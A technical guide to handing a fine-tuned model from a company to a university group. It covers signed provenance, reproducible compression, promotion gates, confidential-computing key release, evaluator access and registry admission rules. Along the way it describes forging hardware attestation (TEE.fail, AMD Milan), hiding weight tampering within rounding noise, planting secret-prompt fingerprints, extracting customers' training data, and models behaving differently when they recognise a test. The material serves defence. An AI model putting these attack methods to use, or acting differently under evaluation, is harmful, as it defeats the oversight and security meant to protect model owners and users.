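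Training is harder to record this way than an ordinary software build, and not only because it is long and hard to isolate. It also needs hardware accelerators such as GPUs, which build services for ordinary software seldom have to support. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to find out which data a run used:

- **Logging in the data-loading code.** The library that opens a dataset records its name and version. This misses data that a program reads by another route.
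- **Searching the storage system's logs.** These include every file access, but it is hard to tell which accesses belong to which model.
- **Running the job in a sandbox.** The job declares its inputs and outputs in advance. The sandbox blocks access to anything else and records every input and output. This is the most thorough method, but every team has to use it.

The company's task is easier than Google's. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on one dataset is a much smaller job than training the base model, so the company could reasonably run it in a sandbox. But that would give the group a trustworthy record of only the final step. Both organizations would still depend on whatever the base model's developers chose to publish about its training.

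### What the group can check without retraining the model

Software users can check a build record by rebuilding the program. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian Linux come out identical when testers rebuild them. A group that repeated a company's training run could not expect identical weights, because chips differ in how they round numbers, unless the company had fixed the order of every operation, as Gensyn did. The group would also need the company's data, random seeds and exact software versions.

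The group could replay part of the run instead. If the company saved 101 checkpoints, the group could pick two of the 100 stretches between them, repeat that training and see whether the results were close to the saved checkpoints. This would take about 2% of the computation of a full run, but if the company had faked a single stretch, the group would have only a 2% chance of picking it. The group would also have to decide how large a difference to accept, and a dishonest company could hide changes within that margin.

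Other checks are cheaper:

| Claim in the record | What the group can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Output hash | Compute the hash of the delivered manifest | Whether the rest of the record is true |
| Base model | Download the named version, check its hash and compare its weights with the company's | Whether the base model is safe |
| Dataset | Ask to see it, and check its hash | Whether the company trained on this dataset and no other |
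| Training code | Read the named commit | Whether the run used this code |
| Test score | Run the test again | Whether the company trained on the test questions |

Comparing weights is useful because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. If the company had started from a different model, the differences would probably be large throughout.

A test score is the easiest claim to check thoroughly. Suppose the company reports that its model answered 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. If the group asks the same questions with random sampling turned off, it should get almost the same score. The group can then write 1,000 new questions of similar difficulty and test the model on those. Chance could move the score by about 3.5 percentage points, so a fall to 78% would mean little, but a fall to 65% would suggest the company had trained the model on the test questions.

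### Inventories and signed claims

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software that went into a system. The two main formats are CycloneDX, which has a version for machine learning called ML-BOM, and SPDX, an international standard for software inventories. These inventories differ from attestations, which carry a signature identifying who vouches for a claim.

If the publisher of a dataset announces that it contained poisoned examples, an organization that runs 200 models could search its inventories and find the six that used it. Signatures alone would not help with that search, but if an inventory is unsigned, anyone with access to it could delete the dataset from the list, and nobody could prove who did.

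Producers can combine the two by signing the inventory. A model's signed manifest can even use the SPDX format, though the Coalition for Secure AI considers SPDX more elaborate than a signature needs. In 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues doubted that the industry needed a separate ML-BOM. They thought SLSA provenance could hold the supply-chain information and that model cards, which describe a model for its users, usually held the rest. Their view is reasonable for two organizations exchanging one model, and the company's signed record already lists the main ingredients. An organization with hundreds of models from many producers has a greater need for a standard inventory that software can search.

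### Enforcing the claims automatically

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a checkpoint that uses both kinds of document. Producers would put claims about training in in-toto attestations. They would put claims about the release in a CycloneDX inventory, including the file formats, any embedded code, scan results and the permissions that the model needs. The checkpoint, which they call a promotion gate, examines a model before anyone trains, fine-tunes or deploys with it:

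1. It checks the file formats and enforces safe loading.
2. It verifies signatures and provenance statements, if there are any.
3. It scans the files and software packages for malicious code.
4. It can also use results from a monitoring tool that has run the model in isolation.
5. It allows, quarantines or blocks the model, and records the reasons.

In their example, a team downloads a model with no identified signer, in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and lists possible remedies, such as converting the files or obtaining a signature. If a sandbox test then shows the model trying to contact an outside server, the gate can block it.

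Tan and colleagues report no measurements. They plan to measure delays, false alarms and coverage, which they define as the share of an attack's steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. Coverage could overstate how well the gate works, because a missing signature might trigger a rule without anyone stopping the attack. How much the gate quarantines may matter more. Few producers publish signed training records, so a strict gate would quarantine most models, and staff might get used to approving exceptions without looking closely.

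Simpler gates that check only signatures already exist. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes a Sigstore add-on for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers. The add-on verifies a model's signature before the software that uses the model starts, but only for jobs that an operator has labeled. Red Hat distributes a version of the add-on. According to the same paper, enforcing the check at download is still manual, even for NVIDIA's signed models.

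### Lineage through fine-tuning, merging and compression

The company derived its model directly from a base model, and the university group may modify it further. Whoever changes a model should sign the new version and list the hash of every parent model.

The record for a fine-tuned model needs to include the exact version of the base model, as well as the data and code. The base version is especially important if the company sends only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, because the same adapter on a different base produces a different model.

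Merging combines the weights of two or more parent models, often by averaging them. If a weight is 0.50 in one parent and 0.30 in the other, a merge that takes 60% of the first and 40% of the second gives 0.42. The record should list all the parents and their proportions. With those and the merging software, the group could recompute the merge in minutes, so a claim about a merge is much easier to check than a claim about training.

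Compression also applies a fixed procedure to existing weights, so it should be just as easy to check, but producers rarely publish enough information. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained usable weight files. For 148 of them, an outsider could obtain the source material for the compression. None recorded the full build environment, including the compiler and its settings, partly because GGUF has no field for this information. Under Liu and Tsai's rules, nobody could therefore verify any of the 198.

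One missing setting controls whether the processor rounds between a multiplication and an addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 1.02 − 1.02 = 0. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 1.0201 − 1.02 = 0.0001. Compression software makes many such calculations when it chooses how to scale each block of weights, so this setting can change the finished file.

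Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories. The published information was not enough to reproduce any of the files in the most popular 4-bit format. After they worked out the rounding setting and, for some models, which parts the publisher had compressed more heavily, they matched seven of the eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors and five on ARM processors. They also found a rounding setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Compression, unlike most training, is therefore repeatable if publishers record what they did.

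An exact match matters because a looser test leaves room for tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could hide random changes to about 0.2% of the weights among the harmless differences between computers. That would be 14 million weights in the company's model. A carefully targeted change could escape their statistical test altogether.

A signature from the person who compressed the model does not solve this problem, because that person could add a backdoor and sign the result. The safest course for the group is to compress the company's signed weights itself. It should record the software version, compiler settings and compression recipe. It should also keep the calibration file, which holds measurements the software uses to identify the most important weights, because Liu and Tsai could not recreate one exactly. These steps do not help if the original weights are malicious, since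 compressing them correctly will still produce a perfect match.

### How flagged models spread

Most of what outsiders know about a model's ancestry comes from unsigned labels that uploaders add to its page. Nguyen and colleagues used these labels in their October 2026 study to trace the 16,977 Hugging Face models that a scanner had flagged. They also searched public code on GitHub and in Spaces, Hugging Face's hosted web applications.

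| Where flagged models turned up | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged models mentioned in at least one GitHub project | 3,757 (22.1%) |
| GitHub projects that mention one | 5,040 |
| Software packages from projects that mention one | 185 |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged model | 419, of which 43 were also flagged |
| Spaces that mention one | 1,239 |

The text classifier with 24 derivatives also appears in 449 GitHub projects and 82 Spaces. Five projects distribute it in container images, which are ready-to-run software bundles. Only four of its derivatives have switched to safetensors.

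Not every mention puts someone at risk. The flagged model with the most mentions is one that Hugging Face made for software tests, and a mention in code does not prove that anyone runs it. Nguyen and colleagues looked more closely at how some projects load flagged models and found 553 apparently unsafe cases. These include calls to PyTorch's loader that leave `weights_only` unset. PyTorch has restricted such calls by default since version 2.6, so some of the 553 are safe with an up-to-date version of PyTorch.

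The spread to fine-tuned models is also easy to misread, because developers normally save a fine-tuned model as a new file, which doesn't copy instructions from the parent's pickle. The developer who loads the parent is at risk, but people who download the fine-tuned model may not be. A backdoor in the weights can survive fine-tuning, but the scanner's reports covered almost none of these backdoors. Nguyen and colleagues found none among the 289 models whose loading they examined.

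The study must have missed many derivatives, because uploaders can leave the ancestry label blank or fill it in wrongly. Signed lineage would make the recorded links between models more reliable. Nguyen and colleagues also want machine-readable warnings that follow a flaw from a model to its descendants, since a warning on the parent's page does not reach people who use a derivative.

### False claims and trade secrets

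Meiklejohn and colleagues make the broadest case for signed claims. They argue that attackers are already exploiting weaknesses in the supply chain for open models, and that producers should sign their models and prove facts about their training data. One objection is that a producer can sign a false claim. Another is that an honest record would reveal trade secrets, since a company's data and training methods may be its main advantage over competitors.

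The first objection is correct, but it applies more to some claims than to others. The group can detect a false hash in seconds and a false test score in an afternoon, but a false claim about training data could go undetected for years. The claimant model relies on the signer having a reputation to lose, so it works better for the company, which has a contract with the university, than for an anonymous account opened last week. Independent signers reduce the problem further. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest running tests inside protected hardware that reports the scores, so recipients would not have to take the tester's word for them.

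Hashes partly answer the second objection, because the company can publish the hash of its dataset without publishing the data. If a dispute arises, it can show the dataset to an auditor, who can confirm that it matches the hash. Tan and colleagues propose hashing training settings too, but a competitor could work out the settings from the hash if there were few enough plausible combinations. It could hash 500,000 of them in about a second and see which one matched. To prevent this, the company should add a long random number to the settings before hashing and keep that number secret until it needs to prove the claim.

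Meiklejohn and colleagues show that a company can keep a dataset hidden and still prove that a particular item was, or was not, in it. One standard method is a Merkle tree. The company hashes each example, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which it publishes in its signed record. To prove that one of its 60,000 examples is in the dataset, the company reveals that example and 16 other hashes. The verifier uses them to recompute the final hash and never sees the other examples. If each example's hash also determines its position in the tree, the company can prove an example is absent by showing that its position is empty.

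The university group could use this to check that the company's dataset does not contain the questions from a public test. But the proof covers only exact copies, so a question with one changed comma would count as absent. It also applies only to the dataset that the company hashed, and the company could have trained on something else. There is still no efficient way to tie a signed claim about training data to the resulting model, which *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) identifies as an open problem.

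In a private collaboration, it is simpler for the company to show the full training record to two or three named researchers under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the record's hash. The researchers can then judge whether the data and methods make sense, which they could not do from a hash alone, and the company cannot secretly change the record later.

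## Giving outside collaborators access to a model

Anyone who receives the model's weights can copy all 14 GB in minutes, so the company could lose control of the model even if it keeps its training methods secret. How much it has to share depends on the research. The university group could measure how often the model gives wrong answers only by sending it questions. To find out where in the model a mistake arises, the group would have to read the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

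### Five ways to share the model

| Arrangement | Research it allows | What the group could copy | Can the company withdraw access? | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries through an interface | Tests of behavior | The answers, which it could use to train an imitation | Yes, at once | A server and someone to watch for misuse |
| A workspace on the company's machines | Tests of behavior, study of activations, further training | Whatever leaves the workspace | Yes, except for results already exported | A server, and staff to manage accounts and review exports |
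| Encrypted weights that only a verified machine can open | Whatever the approved software permits | The encrypted files, and whatever the software lets out | Yes, by refusing the key the next time the machine asks | Suitable hardware, a key service and approval of each software version |
| An adapter without the base model | Everything, if the group can get the base model elsewhere. Otherwise only study of the adapter's own numbers | The adapter | No | Almost nothing |
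| Full weights under an agreement | Everything | Everything | No. The group can promise to delete its copies, but the company cannot check | Little money, but the highest risk of a leak |

Researchers call deeper access white-box, but they define the term differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term for access that includes the weights themselves. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for access to activations, gradients (numbers that show how a change in each weight would affect the result) and the ability to fine-tune. The company could offer activations, gradients and fine-tuning from its own servers without giving anyone a copy of the weights. Some risk would remain, because activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of a model, and in some cases its weights.

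In a hosted workspace, the company has to decide how much data may leave. Suppose its model has 32 layers, each of which outputs 4,096 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, the activations take up about 262 KB for one token and 262 MB for a 1,000-token conversation. If the company allowed 10 MB to leave each day, copying out the weights would take nearly four years, but the group could export the activations for only 38 tokens a day. The group should therefore do its analysis inside the workspace and export only charts and summary tables, which an employee can check.

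The workspace also puts the company at risk, because the researchers' programs run on the company's machines. The company should isolate those programs as carefully as the researchers would isolate a model from an unknown source.

### How a verified machine gets the key

Confidential computing lets the group run the model on a machine that the company does not control, without letting the machine's operator read the weights. The company sends the weights encrypted and releases the key only after the machine has proved what it is running. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the rest of the computer never receives. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

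1. The company encrypts the weight files and sends them to the machine. It gives the key to a key service that it controls, along with a list of approved hardware and software.
2. The machine starts the confidential virtual machine. The processor measures the software as it loads, which means that it computes a hash of it.
3. The software inside creates a pair of encryption keys and asks the key service for a random number.
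4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and the new public key. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key. The GPU signs its own report on its firmware and settings.
5. The key service checks both signatures, compares the measurements with its list and confirms that the GPU is in its protected mode. The random number shows that the report is fresh, so nobody can reuse an old one.
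6. The key service encrypts the weight key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Only the software inside can open it, decrypt the weights in protected memory and pass them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

The key service needs both reports because the operator's software decides which GPU to attach. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about models, therefore requires the virtual machine to obtain a signed statement from the GPU before relying on that GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected jobs across many servers, includes a service that checks both kinds of evidence together.

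The proof shows which software started, but the company still has to judge whether that software is safe. If the approved software has a command for saving the weights to disk, the group can use it. For the same reason, no researcher can have an administrator's login inside the virtual machine. Each new analysis program changes the measurement, so the company has to approve it before the key service will release the key. This process suits a fixed set of tests better than exploratory research, where people rewrite their programs several times a day.

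To withdraw access, the company sets the key service to refuse the machine's requests. A machine that already has the key keeps it until it shuts down, so the approved software should request permission again at regular intervals, for example daily, and stop if the service refuses.

### What the protection costs in speed

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested Mistral-7B, a model of the same size as the company's, on one H100 GPU in Google's cloud. At ten requests per second, protection made the average wait for the first token 21.8% longer. Total output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, a drop of 15%. (The paper gives the gap as 17.7% because it divides by the lower number.)

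Newer hardware and careful tuning can do much better. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured these costs on B200 GPUs:

| Job | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Answering on one GPU, standard software with unfavorable settings | 35% to 39% |
| Answering on one GPU, tuned and patched software | Under 1% |
| Answering on four GPUs, tuned | About 1.5% |
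| Answering on eight GPUs, tuned | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The slowdown comes from communication with the GPU, which calculates as fast as before. The main processor controls the GPU through a stream of small commands, and encrypting that channel increased the time per command from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test program that sent 181 commands for each step of text generation, protection lengthened the step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When Asad and Grunseid recorded all the commands in advance and submitted them as one package, the step took 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it.

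Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing that the technology slows models down very little, but they explain what causes the slowdown and how to reduce it. Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause of their 15% slowdown, so it is unclear how much of it tuning would remove. A group without a specialist should plan for the larger slowdown. The encrypted link carries about 10 GB per second, so loading the company's 14 GB of weights would take under two seconds.

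The GPU's generation also affects what the hardware protects. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts its traffic with the main processor but not its own memory or the direct links between GPUs. The next generation encrypts both. A 7-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU, so the unencrypted links would matter little to the group.

### How attackers have forged the proof

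Neither speed test covered security, and researchers have broken the protection. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that fits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. The processor encrypts that traffic, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an attacker can build a dictionary of these values and recognize them when they reappear.

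Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to recover a key that certifies Intel's reports from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign a false report for any computer. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA report as their own, which let them run AI jobs without protection while every check succeeded. If the university group did this, the company's key service would send the model's key to an ordinary computer.

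Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), both treat physical attacks as outside what their products promise to stop, and AMD plans no fix. This is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider with guarded buildings. It leaves a serious gap here, because the people who control the machine in the university's laboratory are the ones from whom the company wants to protect its weights.

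The company and the group could rent a machine in a commercial data center that neither can enter. Chuang and colleagues suggest giving secrets only to specific processors known to be in secure places, or checking a machine's location before trusting it. The company's key service could keep a list of those processors.

Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker runs their own code in an outdated version of the chip's security firmware and extracts the secret seed for the keys that sign the chip's reports. These reports include the firmware version so that recipients can reject outdated machines, but an attacker with the seed can claim any version. The company should therefore refuse all Milan processors, whatever firmware version they report.

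### What an adapter gives away

Fine-tuning a model changes the numbers in some or all of its weight matrices. A common type of adapter stores the changes to each matrix as two thin matrices that produce a full-sized one when multiplied. For example, multiplying the column (1, 2, 3) by the row (4, 5, 6) gives a 3 by 3 matrix with the rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18), so the adapter stores six numbers instead of nine. The adapter's rank is the number of such column-and-row pairs, and a higher rank can represent more complicated changes.

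An adapter saves more space on larger matrices. In a model of width 4,096, a square matrix contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, the adapter uses one matrix of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096, with a total of 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many. If the company adapts four such matrices in each of 32 layers, the whole adapter has about 16.8 million numbers. At 2 bytes each, they take up 34 MB, compared with 14 GB for the full model.

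An adapter's small size doesn't make it safer to share. If the base model is public, anyone who gets the adapter can add it to the base and run the company's model, so sharing the 34 MB adapter gives away as much as sharing the full 14 GB model. The adapter also carries whatever the model learned from the company's private data.

If the base model is private, sending only the adapter protects the company because a thief could not run it without the base. The group could not run it either, so the company could instead host the base on its own servers and let the group train and keep its own adapters.

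The company also has to plan for an adapter before training. If it has already fine-tuned all the weights, the changes probably won't fit into a rank-16 adapter. It would have to train again or accept an approximation that behaves somewhat differently from the model it tested.

### Private data in the weights

The company trained its model on 60,000 support chats, and someone with the weights may be able to recover some of what customers wrote. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training text, sometimes enough that the model can reproduce a passage word for word. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) distinguishes three attacks. Model inversion gives a general idea of the training data, membership inference tests whether a particular text was in it, and extraction recovers the text itself.

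Membership inference is easier when the attacker can compare the model with its base. Suppose a customer's message has 20 tokens, and the base model gives each token a probability of 0.3 while the company's model gives each one 0.9. The whole message is then 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times more probable under the company's model. Training on support chats makes every support message more likely, so this ratio alone doesn't prove that the message was in the training data. A careful attacker would write similar messages that no customer sent and check whether the real one has an unusually high ratio compared with them.

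Extracting training data can be as simple as starting a conversation and letting the model continue it. Microsoft's backdoor scanner recovers poisoned training examples this way, and the same method might recover a customer's chat. It could also work through a query interface, because the model returns the memorized text as an ordinary answer. But with an interface, the company can log the questions, filter the answers and shut off access, none of which it can do once the group has the weights.

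The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises producers to remove unnecessary and identifying details before training, or to replace sensitive text with synthetic text. It also recommends differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example has much influence on the model. It acknowledges that disguising the data limits the harm from extraction but does not prevent it.

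The company can test for memorization before it shares anything. It could give the model the first half of each chat and count how often the model completes the rest word for word, ignoring stock phrases that the base model also produces. If the model did this for 60 of the 60,000 chats, the rate would be only 0.1%, but 60 customers' messages could leak.

### What a fingerprint can establish after a leak

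If a suspicious model appears on a hub, the company will want to know whether it is a copy of the company's own model and, if so, which recipient had that copy. A hash identifies an exact copy, but a thief can change the hash by changing one weight. A fingerprint is a feature of a model that survives small changes.

A company can check whether a suspicious model was derived from its own by comparing their weights, since a close match shows a common origin. But if the company fine-tuned a public base model, every other fine-tuned version of that base will also resemble its model. The company should therefore subtract the base's weights from both models and compare only the changes. If those match closely, the suspicious model almost certainly came from the company's.

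If the thief offers the model only through an interface, the company can't compare weights. It could prepare for this by training the model to give unusual replies to a few secret prompts. If each reply is one of 1,000 equally likely words, an unrelated model has a one in 1,000 chance of getting one right and a one in a million billion chance of getting five right.

The company could tell recipients apart by giving each one a copy with different secret replies. Each copy would need its own manifest and signature. Two recipients who compared their copies could find the differences and try to remove them, and further fine-tuning might also erase the replies. A missing fingerprint therefore doesn't show that a model is unrelated.

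A perfect match identifies the copy that leaked but doesn't show who leaked it. An intruder may have stolen the group's files, or someone at the company may have leaked the group's version. The group could also suspect the company of choosing the prompts after the leak to fit the evidence. To rule this out, the company can write down the prompts and replies, add a long random number, and give a hash of the whole record to a third party before delivering the model. It should also tell the group that secret prompts exist, since they are technically a backdoor and a scanner might find them.

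### Weight theft and the work that followed RAND's report

Each recipient also gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. If every organization holding the weights had a 2% chance of a break-in each year, sharing them with five partners would raise the yearly chance of at least one break-in from 2% to about 11%.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, has shaped much of the discussion. It considers attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations and defines five security levels. A summary of the same title from Irregular, a co-author's company, counts 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights.

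Much of the later work concerns the top level, Security Level 5. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which defines the level as protection that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state hackers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people from AI companies, government, data centers and chipmakers are working on a plan for reaching it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes buildings made for running trained models. The design divides the system into separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction.

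RAND has also extended its framework to cover know-how as well as weights. A company can lock its weights in one place, but RAND points out that research insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. This makes them much harder to contain, and visitors keep what they have learned after they leave.

Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that competition will not lead AI companies to protect their models enough. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and if it spends heavily on security, it may fall behind rivals that don't. This argument is weaker for a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from a public one. A theft would mainly hurt the company and its customers, and defenses against state hackers would cost far more than the model is worth.

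### How much outside evaluators should see

Organizations that test the most powerful models for safety want far more access than a query interface provides. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while the developer is using it internally. Other risks depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, so evaluators have reason to examine activations as well as answers. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that outside evaluators "rarely — if ever" saw a model's internals, training data or even basic documentation.

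Developers reply that much of this information would also help thieves and competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives these reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Its solution is to show the information to a few evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the terms. Six researchers received company laptops, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports and can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data and details of the model's architecture. METR may say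 publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

OpenAI announced a narrower program with four organizations on 16 November. Its statement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says assessors may see model checkpoints, source code and training data, among other things, depending on what each evaluation needs. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. They can query unfinished models and read relevant code and training results, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which employees the Apollo team can interview. But it has agreed not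 to hide something merely because it is unflattering, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work.

Critics compared these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the program and its choice of partners but concluded that it falls short of Altman's promise.

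Fear of losing know-how explains most of these restrictions better than fear of weight theft does. An evaluator can query a model on OpenAI's machines without ever having a copy of it, and interviewing an employee doesn't expose the weights. But Anthropic also risks losing know-how, and it encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues.

Evaluators also need enough time to use their access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.)

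The company could offer the university group a small version of Anthropic's arrangement, with a desk, a company laptop and a workspace that holds the weights. The researchers could study activations for several weeks, and no copy of the model would leave the building. But other researchers couldn't repeat their experiments without a similar invitation.

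## Review, approval and recall between two organizations

If the company agrees to send the university group a full copy of the weights, the two organizations have to decide who runs each check, who can refuse the model, and who can withdraw it if they discover a flaw months later.

### From release to approval

The company carries out steps 1 to 3 and the group does the rest. The group checks the signer before it spends time on the files, and no software loads the model until step 7.

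| Step | Person responsible | Evidence to keep | Stop or refuse if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the file list | Company's model developer | Signed manifest and training record | A file has no stated purpose |
| 2. Approve the release | Company's release manager | Signed approval with the manifest's hash, and results of the memorization test | The model repeats customers' messages, or nobody has signed the agreement |
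| 3. Send the files | Company's release manager | Date, commit, and the hash sent over a separate channel | The group's named contact does not confirm the hash |
| 4. Quarantine the files | Group's system administrator | Read-only copy, with its source and download time | Anyone has already opened the files elsewhere |
| 5. Check the signer, then the hashes | Group's reviewer | Output and version of the verification tool | The signer is wrong or any file differs |
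| 6. Review and scan the files | Group's reviewer | Scan results, and an explanation for each changed setting or template line | There is a pickle, remote code, an unexplained change or a failed scan |
| 7. Load and test in a sandbox | A researcher | Prompts, scores and a log of attempted file and network access | The model's process tries something abnormal, or a score misses a limit set beforehand |
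| 8. Decide | Group's leader | Dated decision | Any earlier evidence is missing |
| 9. Admit one version | Group's system administrator | Registry entry with the hash | The stored files do not match the decision |

The release manager should not be the person who trained the model, and the group's leader should not approve a model alone if the leader's own project depends on it.

The quarantine step follows *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the U.S. National Security Agency wrote with six other agencies. The agencies advise organizations to inspect imported models in a "secure development zone" before considering them for training or deployment.

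If the group refuses a file, it should send the company its evidence and ask for a corrected release. If the group instead deleted a stray pickle file and carried on, which would be quicker, the folder would no longer match the signed manifest, and a later reviewer could not tell the deletion from tampering.

Sometimes the group will want a model that fails a condition, such as an old audio model that exists only as a pickle. In the European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), ETSI tells operators to justify in writing any use of a poorly documented or poorly secured model, assess the risk and add controls. The group could do the same and give each exception an end date.

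The decision can be short. With invented details, it might read:

```
Model:          support-model-7b
Manifest hash:  5a1e…
Signer:         the company's release key
Approved use:   research on wrong answers; no tools, no confidential data
Evidence:       review folder 17
Approved by:    group leader, 12 January
Review by:      12 July, or sooner if the use changes
```

This approval covers one hash and one use. If the company corrects the chat template, the group can reuse its review of the unchanged files, but it should repeat the behavioral tests because a template alone can change a model's answers.

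### The internal registry and its admission rule

An approval achieves little if a researcher can still download a different version from the hub. The group therefore needs an internal registry that stores only approved versions. The administrator can add models to it, and everyone else can only read them. The machines that run models should be able to reach the registry but not public hubs.

An admission rule is a condition that software checks before it starts a model. The group's rule could be:

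1. The company's release key signed the manifest.
2. All the weights are in safetensors.
3. The model needs no Python code from a repository.
4. The group has recorded a pass in every required test for this exact hash.

On a single server, a short script can apply the rule. The administrator gives the script a list of approved hashes and removes researchers' permission to start models in any other way.

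Larger organizations can enforce the signature condition with Sigstore's add-on for Kubernetes. According to Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, an administrator specifies the location of the model and its signature, the exact signer and the service that confirmed the signer's identity. When someone submits a job with the right label, the add-on inserts a small program that verifies the model before the job's own software runs. If verification fails, the job doesn't start.

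A job without the label starts unchecked, and adding the label later has no effect until someone recreates the job. The administrator therefore needs another rule that rejects unlabeled jobs. The model's folder should also be read-only. Sigstore called the add-on alpha software in its undated post, but Red Hat has since distributed version 1.3.1, so that description may be out of date.

The add-on checks only the signature. To cover the other three conditions, the group's reviewer can add a second signature with the group's own approval key once all four hold. The add-on then checks the group's signature instead of the company's. The reviewer should store the group's signature outside the model's folder, or the company's signature check will report an added file.

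Kubernetes (2023) describes a controller for container images that can reject a job before the cluster downloads anything. The Sigstore project aims to do the same for models.

### Packaging models for a container registry

Many organizations already run a registry for container images, with logins, access rules and logs. They can store models there too, using a general package format from the Open Container Initiative (OCI), which sets container standards. *ModelPack* shows a repository much like the company's turned into one package, with the weight shards and settings files as separate layers and a manifest that lists them.

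ModelPack is a specification for such packages from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). Docker had developed a competing format. According to CNCF's *Advancing AI Model Interoperability with Docker and ModelPack* (2026), Docker's packaging command can now produce either format, so a company that uses Docker's tool can send a package that other ModelPack tools can open.

KitOps is a free program that packs, sends and unpacks models in ModelPack's format or its own. CNCF accepted it in March 2025 at the "Sandbox" level, for early projects. KitOps can compare two packages, and users can attach scan reports as signed attestations. An automated release process can then block any package that lacks these attestations.

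The main security benefit is that people can request a package by its hash, and such a request can only return the files the group approved. Researchers usually request a package by a tag, such as `support-model-7b:approved`, but anyone with permission to change tags can point that tag at different files. The registry's manifest differs from the one the company signed, so the decision record should include the hashes of both.

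KitOps checks the hash of every layer when it unpacks a model and stops if one doesn't match. Its documentation assumes that the user trusts the registry. An intruder who controlled the registry could replace both the files and the manifest. Every check would then succeed for a researcher who requested the package by tag, but one who used the approved hash would get an error.

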